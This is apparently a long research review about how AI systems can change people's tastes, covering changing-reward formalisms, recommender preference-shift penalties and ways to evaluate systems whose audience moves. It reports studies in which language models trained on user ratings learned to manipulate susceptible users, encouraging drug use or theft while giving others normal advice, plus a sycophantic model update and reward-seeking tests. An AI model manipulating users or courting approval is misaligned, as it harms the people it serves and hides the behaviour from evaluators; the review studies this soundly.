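The closest thing to a measured change in preference comes from the end of Yakura and colleagues' experiment, when participants saw pictures of objects and chose the better of two names for each. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, when 50% would have meant no effect. Because participants were randomly assigned, the shift can be attributed to the chatbot. But the two names were near-synonyms, and participants chose between them minutes after a game in which one had been the useful word. Preferring that word doesn't necessarily mean that someone's sense of humor has changed or that they now find text full of AI's favorite words more pleasant to read.

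Juzek suggests that repeated exposure might make AI's phrasing more acceptable each year, since people tend to prefer what is familiar. This is plausible, but the decline in the use of "delve" suggests that exposure can also lead people to recognize a style and turn against it.

Other findings measure taste at only one point in time. General readers often preferred AI passages to human ones. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, heavy AI users were as satisfied with their essays as the control group, even though they found them less creative and less in their own voice. Neither result shows what these people would have liked before they had read much AI writing. Chatbot Arena's voters have become harsher over time, but that change concerns whether answers are good enough, not which style people prefer.

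No published study seems to have tracked whether people rate the same stories, jokes or pictures differently after months of exposure to AI's style, with a similar unexposed group for comparison. Such a group gets harder to find every year. Word counts can't show whether taste has changed, because a phrase can spread through people's writing just because an AI assistant suggested it, even as readers grow tired of it.

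## Which audience a system should answer to

Even if researchers could measure exactly how AI had changed people's taste, a developer would still have to decide whether to serve the old taste or the new one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this choice with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier request and her present one.

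The assistant may also have helped change her mind. Suppose its developer trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her health worries made her more satisfied than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but is truly content, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified. Someone judging a joke also has to choose between its original audience and its present one, but here the system helps create the later audience.

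### A reward function that can change

Developers usually model an AI's task as a Markov decision process, in which the AI takes actions, each action changes its situation, and a fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" $\theta$ that a person might be in. A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action $a_t$ can now affect both the next situation $s_{t+1}$ and the person's next cognitive state:

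$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same step can get a different score from each of a person's possible selves, so a developer who wants a total has to choose which self does the scoring. Over $H$ steps, the total could use the person's cognitive state at the start, at each step or at the end:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

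Suppose Maya's video app chooses her comedy for two evenings. At first she prefers wordplay, and would give an evening of it 5 points and an evening of slapstick 2. After one evening of slapstick, she would prefer slapstick, and would give it 9 points and wordplay 3. An evening of wordplay would then restore her original preference.

| Scored by | Wordplay twice | Slapstick twice |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at the start | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
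| Her taste on each evening | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Her taste at the end | 5 + 5 = 10 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

Maya would choose wordplay at the start. An app that maximizes her total enjoyment, judging each evening by her taste at the time, shows her slapstick instead, because one bad evening makes her easier to please on the next. If the app judges every evening by her taste at the end, even the bad evening counts in its favor, because she now approves of it in retrospect. She does enjoy herself more by then, so it is hard to say what has gone wrong.

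Scoring by Maya's taste at the start removes the app's reason to convert her, but it can lock her into that taste. Suppose she already prefers slapstick when the developer records her taste. Between the two evenings, a friend takes her to a wordplay show, and she comes to prefer wordplay. The app still picks slapstick, because her recorded taste gives it 9 points and wordplay only 3, and the evening makes her prefer slapstick again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the record may not help, because by the time the developer asks again, Maya will say she likes slapstick.

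### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, partly by applying them to an example in which an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob gives the first exposure −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each later exposure +100. After three exposures, his total enjoyment is +100.

| Objective | Whose taste decides | What goes wrong |
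|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Making people easier to please pays off |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so converting Bob pays off after one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Taste can become locked in, or the person can end up miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The tastes the person would have had without the AI | The AI has no reason to improve on those tastes, and may still influence them |
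| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave tastes to develop as they would have without it | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no thought for later | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One taste that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can drive the person away from it |
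| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every taste the person could come to have must rate the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

Serving someone's original wishes can change the person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant that follows his original wishes will persuade him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he is.

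A developer also can't prevent influence just by stopping the AI from planning ahead. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but makes people trust a site less later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. In Bob's case, though, the system gains from influencing him under real-time reward because it looks ahead.

Carroll and colleagues think recommenders trained to maximize long-term engagement roughly follow the real-time objective. They compare standard RLHF to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

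### Penalizing changes in taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attempt to limit this kind of influence. The team first trained a model on users' past choices to predict how a recommender not yet deployed would change their tastes. They then compared the predicted tastes with two they considered fairly safe, the user's initial taste and the taste the user would have developed by seeing random recommendations, which they call the natural shift. The new recommender trains on the sum of three scores, which rate its choices by the user's current, initial and natural tastes.

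The paper tested this on simulated users who tend to adopt whatever taste is convenient. Without the two extra scores, a recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 by users' current tastes, but −0.08 by their initial tastes and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the extra scores, it got 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement, measured by current tastes, fell by about 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

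The researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would benefit the recommender, and real users are more complicated than simulated ones. Predicted tastes can also make a manipulative recommender look better than it is. When the researchers trained an unpenalized recommender on predicted users, their model estimated that its three scores totaled 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The model still correctly ranked it below the penalized recommender.

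Random recommendations aren't obviously the right standard. If Maya comes to love an obscure comedian she would never have found by chance, the penalty may count her new enthusiasm against the app.

### Models that learn to win approval

In simulations, language models have learned to manipulate users for approval without anyone telling them to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes small models trained on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, the models learned to encourage drug use or theft when a user would reward them for it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model learned to recognize them and gave almost everyone else normal advice, so an average rating could easily miss the manipulation.

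OpenAI had a milder problem with real users. Its April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says this and other changes may together have made the model sycophantic. According to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

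El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Real people preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The share of its sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other, so training for approval doesn't always make a model less honest. The models also mostly changed people's beliefs about a product or an event, not their taste.

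A trial with real people comes closer to showing that AI can change what they want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some talked to versions that sought a relationship with them, and others talked to colder versions. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet after the month, those who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship. In a separate group, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

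Which chatbot is better therefore depends on whether we judge it by how much people enjoy it or by how much they want more of it, and on when we ask them. The researchers set the chatbots' warmth themselves, so the trial shows a weakness that training on approval could exploit, but doesn't show that such training has exploited it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions got higher ratings than average. But ratings were well below average in conversations that showed people acting against their own values, often with signs of regret. The researchers also used a standard preference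 model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose the best of up to 32 responses. This did not change harmful influence much.

### The case for changing people's taste

People admire many artists, such as the composer John Cage, because they changed their audience's taste. A comedian with a new kind of absurd joke may perform for weeks before anyone laughs, and a designer may make last year's coat look wrong to people who loved it. If it is wrong to influence what people like, then Cage, the comedian and the designer have all done something wrong. Their audiences' tastes changed, like those of Maya, who disliked her first evening of slapstick and loved the second.

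The mathematics is the same for good cases and bad ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's story can be changed so that the influence seems desirable, without changing any of the numbers. For example, the AI might be giving him difficult novels, which he hates at first and later can't do without. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) add that schools and public health campaigns shape people's preferences on purpose, and that Aristotle thought moral education should do so.

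One possible rule permits influence that helps people learn what they like. Under that rule, Maya's app would be blameless if she had always had a taste for slapstick without knowing it. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people's values sometimes change without any learning, in which case the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Some of Cage's listeners may have changed in this way.

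Another approach is to ask people how they would like their tastes to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call these wishes preference-change preferences in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Maya might ask her app to broaden her sense of humor or to leave it alone. This would settle some cases, but people rarely have wishes about tastes they can't yet imagine, and an AI could also influence the wishes.

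### Whether AI is different from an artist

Someone who wants to restrict AI but not artists needs to identify a relevant difference between them. ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, but pop stars and film studios also reach huge audiences, so scale may not be enough of a difference. Reaching more people presumably makes a good change better, but it also makes mistakes more harmful, and harder to detect because fewer unaffected people are left to compare with.

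An AI can also tailor its influence to each person, whereas a comedian tells the whole room the same joke. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a company could use this to shift people gradually toward its own goals. So far, there is little evidence that tailoring adds much. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot a memory of past conversations made little difference to most outcomes. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a model for advice on five days, and several of the changes over time came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization.

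The problem may be that so much AI influence comes from a common source. Artists pull their audiences in many directions, so the next band can win back a listener whom Cage has converted. Different language models often give the same answers, so their influence may add up. This is a good argument for more variety, but not for a ban on influence. An AI that led each listener to different music would avoid the objection but might change people's tastes just as much.

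Intent seems to separate Cage, who had something he wanted people to hear, from an app that changes taste because that raises its score, but many comedians want laughs above all, and many designers want sales. A model can also manipulate people when nobody intends it to. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, in 8.8% of its replies about public policy without explicit steering toward manipulation, and in 30.3% when researchers explicitly steered it that way.

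Researchers can test whether a model aims for approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a method of teaching a model that its grader wants one thing and its user another, then checking whose preference the model follows. A model that followed its grader's preference would be like an artist who makes whatever sells rather than one who keeps doing unpopular work.

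Disclosure might matter more, because people at a comedy club know that the performers are trying to influence them, while users of an app may not know that it has learned to change their taste or that its maker benefits from this. Yet film scores also affect people who don't notice them, and few viewers feel wronged. A company could publish what it trains its models to maximize, which would make its influence more honest but perhaps not much weaker. The people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, and many still became attached to it.

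An audience can usually refuse an artist's influence by leaving. People can also close an app, so any difference between the app and the artist would have to be that the app weakens their wish to leave. In the same trial, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less over the month but grew sadder about parting from it. That kind of influence is hard to justify by a person's tastes, whether earlier or later ones. But slot machines designed by people can have the same effect, and the objection doesn't apply to an AI that people enjoy more the longer they use it. Most people also approve of schools teaching poetry to children who aren't free to leave.

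Since AI systems can't avoid influencing people, Kanwal and Tran propose limiting that influence. They would restrict how far a system may shift someone's preferences and how much conflict it may cause between short-term wants and deeper values. They would also require the person to endorse the result afterwards. Alice, happily eating her fast food, would meet that last requirement. A strict limit on preference shifts could have protected her, but it might also have stopped an AI that made music like Cage's.

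## How to test a system whose target can move

A limit on how far an AI may shift people's preferences, like the one Kanwal and Tran propose, works only if someone can measure the shift. If approval of a comedy app's jokes rises from 50% to 70% in a year, an ordinary test can't show whether the jokes or the audience changed. Better test designs can help separate the two, but they take time and money, and a company that wants a good result can manipulate all of them.

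### Naming the audience and reporting the spread

The easiest improvement is for developers to describe the tests they already run in more detail. Nobody can check the claim that a model's jokes are "70% funny", but the developer could make it checkable by reporting that in November 2026, 400 British adults read 50 of the jokes alone on their phones, knowing that an AI wrote them, and liked 35 on average. Another team could repeat that test a year later, and readers could see whom the developer didn't ask.

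The spread of scores should also be reported with the average. In Hopkins and colleagues' study of designers, the advertising image that reminded one reviewer of luxury fashion photography got scores from 1 to 4 for visual appeal on a five-point scale. The researchers named the exact models they tested and published the individual responses, so other people can study the disagreement. But each field had a panel of about five, which can easily miss a minority taste. If a third of the audience loves a joke, there is about a 13% chance that none of five randomly chosen judges will love it.

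A developer can game this kind of report by trying ten audiences and reporting only the one that laughed most. Naming the audience before collecting any ratings prevents that.

### Testing on data from an earlier system

Companies with years of user data can test a new recommender without collecting new ratings. They hide some of the old ratings and check whether the new system puts the items that people rated highly near the top of its list. But people mostly rated what an earlier recommender showed them, so a new system that resembles the old one has an unfair advantage.

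Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, measured this bias with music ratings from Yahoo!. About 5,400 users had also rated ten songs that Yahoo! picked at random, which gave the researchers a fairer test. On the ordinary data, one system beat another by 0.270 to 0.266, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On the random songs it lost by 0.169 to 0.172. Both gaps are tiny, though statistically significant. Five heavily rated songs out of 1,000 were responsible for the first system's win. It was far better at ranking those five, and worse on the other 995, which had 92% of the ratings. (The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, but in a strict case the second system would have had to win on both sets of songs.)

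They then ranked 104 versions of various recommenders. Their correlations imply that the ordinary test put about 81% of pairs of versions in the same order as the test on random songs did. For a smaller dataset in which 290 people shopped for coats, the figure was only 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Scoring the heavily rated items separately and then giving them only their fair share of the total raised the figures to about 86% and 64%.

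Companies can show only a few random recommendations because users find them annoying. Random recommendations also remove only one kind of bias. If Maya came to love slapstick by using the old app, she will rate randomly chosen slapstick highly, and her ratings won't distinguish this new taste from one she always had.

### Forecasts that nobody can revise

A developer can also have the system forecast how people will respond to a work before its release, seal the forecast, and later score it against the actual responses. The system can't have learned those responses from old data, because they don't exist when it makes the forecast.

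The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an app forecasts an 80% chance that most viewers will watch a clip to the end. The forecast scores 0.04 if they do and 0.64 if they don't. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. But if only a fifth of all clips succeed, someone who knows nothing else about them can score 0.16 by always forecasting 20%, so a score means little unless this base rate is reported with it.

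In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) made this comparison on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. On the more recent half, four Claude models without web access scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the base rate scored about 0.216. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), leading models of the time scored between 0.18 and 0.22 on 1,367 events, about as well as the betting market. Much stronger models have come out since. Only 14 of the recent questions in Li and colleagues' study were about entertainment, so it can't show how well the models understood taste.

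It also shows why developers should lock forecasts before the outcomes are known. Li and colleagues treat every question settled after June 2025 as too recent for the Claude models to have learned the answer in training. But by the dates they list, the training data for three of the four models ran to July 2025 or later, so those models may have seen some of the answers.

*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) avoided this problem by freezing its predictions of which brands language models would mention, then scoring them hours to weeks later. In four rounds, it also set a pass mark in advance that required beating three simple baselines on two scores, and its predictions passed every time. The "audience" in this study was language models rather than people. *Forecasting the Buzz* (2025) comes closer to predicting what people respond to, using a language model's reasoning to help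 predict how popular a hashtag will become.

Locked forecasts require little beyond waiting for the results. If a model's forecasts beat the base rate in January but no longer do in December, its audience's tastes have probably changed, though the scores don't show why. To keep a company from promoting its predicted hits, testers should promote clips at random and hide the forecasts from the staff who display them. The company should also have to forecast every clip, or it could skip the hard ones.

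### An exposed panel and an unexposed one

To find out whether a system changes taste, researchers can randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the system for several months and keep it from the other. Both groups judge the same jokes at the start and at the end. Suppose approval changes like this:

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the app | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
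| Not exposed | 50% | 55% | +5 points |

The unexposed group's 5-point change is an estimate of general drift, including changes in the wider culture and the effect of judging the same jokes twice. Subtracting it from the exposed group's 20-point change leaves 15 points that the researchers can attribute to the app.

This subtraction assumes that the exposed group would also have risen by 5 points without the app. That is plausible if people were randomly assigned to the groups, but not if the app's subscribers are compared with everyone else, because people who sign up for a comedy app may already be starting to like its kind of joke. The unexposed group also has to avoid hearing the app's jokes from friends. Otherwise the app may have caused some of their 5-point rise too, in which case its real effect would be larger than 15 points. Finally, judging a joke for the second time has to affect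 both groups equally, which may be false if months with the app have made the exposed group more sensitive to repetition.

People's tastes can also appear to change because some of them quit. Suppose 100 people start using the app, 50 of them like a certain joke, and 20 of those who dislike it leave. Approval among the remaining 80 is then 62.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. The researchers should therefore pay people to give their final judgments even if they have stopped using the app.

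The groups have to be fairly large. If each person judges one joke, the final gap of 15 points has a margin of error of about 13 points with 100 people per group and about 4 with 1,000.

Even a precise estimate doesn't show whether people have come to like the app's style or have just become easier to please. Adding human-written jokes in quite different styles would help, because approval of those should also rise if the exposed group has become more generous in general. A company that wants to deny any influence could cheat by testing people on jokes unlike its own or by ending the study after a week.

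The month-long chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues came close to this design, but it measured people's wish for AI companionship rather than their taste in jokes or art. A similar study of taste would be expensive because a company would have to withhold its product from willing customers for months.

### Several communities at once

A panel of people who respond separately can't show what happens when people who have seen the works talk to one another. Researchers can capture this by releasing the same works in several communities that can't see each other, as Music Lab did with songs. A joke that catches on in seven of eight communities probably wasn't just lucky, but if it catches on in only one, a company that had launched it only there would have badly overestimated its appeal. Researchers could also give half the communities one AI system and half another to find out which does better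 once people have influenced one another.

The number of communities matters more than the number of people. Ten thousand people in four communities provide only four independent outcomes, because members of the same community influence one another. Epstein and colleagues judged the 16 worlds in their experiment with AI-generated animals too few to test whether the effect of visible votes depended on the page's layout. They recruited only about half of the 1,000 voters they had planned for.

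The researchers also had to keep information from passing between worlds. The site used cookies to return each visitor to the same world, and the researchers counted only votes from each visitor's first two hours. They counted at most ten votes per person so that a few enthusiasts couldn't decide the result. These rules made the worlds more independent but limited the experiment to first impressions. Every world used the same image generator, so the experiment tested how audiences form a taste for AI pictures, not which AI makes better ones.

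A company could cheat by publicizing only the results from the community where its system did best, or by reusing a hit from one community in the others.

### Judging again after months or years

Ratings on the day of release favor works that make a good first impression. In the Music Lab worlds with inverted charts, the best songs took time to recover. Repeating the judgments later can show which works last, but the audience for a joke may have changed after five years even if the joke hasn't.

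It therefore helps to ask both the original judges and new ones. Suppose 60% of judges like a joke when it comes out, but only 40% of them like it a year later. If 60% of new judges like it on first hearing, the joke has probably worn out for the people who already know it. If only 40% of the new judges like it, the change is wider, perhaps because everyone has heard imitations by then, like the audience that tired of the fridge joke. Including human jokes from the same month would show whether the AI's jokes age faster.

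The main drawback of delayed judgments is that the developer will probably have replaced the model before the results arrive. Delayed judgments may therefore be most useful as a check on quicker tests. If first-week ratings of a hundred jokes predict their ratings two years later, developers have good reason to trust first-week ratings of new jokes, at least until taste changes in some new way. A company can distort the results by promoting its own jokes in the meantime. It can also distort them by choosing afterwards which jokes to test again, so it should have to commit to a list on the day of release.

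Chen and colleagues' study of Chatbot Arena votes comes closest to having people judge the same AI work a second time. It found that people grew harsher toward models that hadn't changed, but the voters saw new answers each time.

### Asking what other people will say

People can report both what they think and what they expect others to think. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses these predictions to correct a mistaken majority. Most people surveyed said that the capital of Pennsylvania was Philadelphia, when it is Harrisburg. The paper's "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

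For example, voters might know that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were, but not know which is the case. Their predictions of the "yes" vote would fall between these figures, averaging perhaps 75%. If only 60% then vote "yes", "no" has 40% of the vote when people predicted 25%, so the rule picks "no". The rule can find the right answer because voters who know that Harrisburg is the capital also expect most people to get the question wrong.

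Prelec and colleagues prove that, with enough ideal voters, the rule always picks the answer that best fits the available evidence. On 490 real questions, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. Some of the questions were about the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule helped by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of the voters chose one.

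Voters can cheat by lying about their predictions. Suppose 40 of 100 people like a joke and everyone predicts 45%, so the joke is less popular than predicted. If 20 of the fans lower their predictions to 5%, the average prediction falls to 37%, and the joke becomes surprisingly popular.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he introduced in 2004, discourages this by paying people according to a score. For someone who gives answer $k$, a common version is

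$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is this person's prediction for each answer $j$. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If the typical predictions for Philadelphia were 75% and 25%, the first term would be 0.47 for "no" and −0.22 for "yes". The second term penalizes inaccurate predictions. In the joke example, lowering a prediction from 45% to 5% would raise the penalty from less than 0.01 to 0.56, though a devoted fan might accept the larger penalty.

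The score also encourages people to answer honestly. Someone who finds a joke funny will usually take her own reaction as a sign that others will too. She therefore expects "funny" to be more common than the group predicts, so she expects that answer to earn the highest score. This holds if the others are also honest and the group is large. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the method works only for questions with a fixed set of answers, so researchers would have to offer choices like "funny" and "not funny" instead of a sliding scale.

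### When there is no fact to find

Suppose 60% of an audience finds a pun funny, but its members had predicted that 75% would. The surprisingly popular answer is "not funny", even though most of them found it funny. In the Philadelphia example, overruling the majority made sense because the minority knew something the majority didn't. On the dispositional account, how funny the pun is to this audience depends on how its members tend to respond, so those who didn't find it funny needn't know anything the others missed.

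On Hume's account, they might be better judges. If so, the rule could find them, provided they also predicted everyone else's mistake. But nobody could look up the right answer, as they could with a map. Prelec and colleagues suggest using their rule for panel decisions about artistic merit, which assumes that the panel can have evidence of merit. They tested it on the prices of artworks, which they could look up.

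The truth serum is meant only to reward people for reporting their own opinions honestly, so it doesn't require a fact about whether the joke is funny. But it assumes that people start with the same beliefs about the audience and learn from their own reactions in the same way. A fan of absurd comedy who knows that her taste is rare may not treat her laughter as evidence about anyone else, and then the theory no longer guarantees that honesty is her best choice.

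The predictions can still be useful without any of these guarantees. If 60% of people privately enjoy a rude joke but expect only 20% of others to enjoy it, a developer has learned that the joke might be more popular than laughter in a club would suggest. If most people are tired of a style but think everyone else still likes it, its popularity may not last.

### Language models as the crowd

Researchers have tried both methods with language models in place of people, mostly on questions of fact. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 125 answers per question from five models and found that the surprisingly popular rule was not reliably better than a single answer. On a small set of very hard yes-or-no questions, the rule chose the wrong answer 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at answering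 correctly.

Some pairs of models made the same choice clearly more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers showed them random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. So when a panel of judge models agrees on which joke is funniest, the reasons may have nothing to do with the joke.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that, for language models, majority voting works better than the surprisingly popular rule. It suggests that this is because capable models have less of the bias that the rule corrects in people. The results of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest instead that models tend to make the same mistakes, so there is rarely an informed minority for the rule to find.

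The truth serum has worked better for training a single model. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer the same true-or-false question many times while a user pressed it to agree with a particular view. They treated the answers as if they came from a crowd and used the truth serum's score as the reward. Training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%, although the reward never used the correct answers. The method needs much more computing power than training on known answers.

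Coordinated answers from one model could also defeat such a reward. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which trains and tests models with a related method, acknowledges that its theorems cover only a single deceptive participant, not several working together. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that some kinds of coordination bring no advantage under their reward. But they reward a model for honestly reporting its own belief, so a model trained this way might sincerely say a joke is funny when the audience doesn't laugh.
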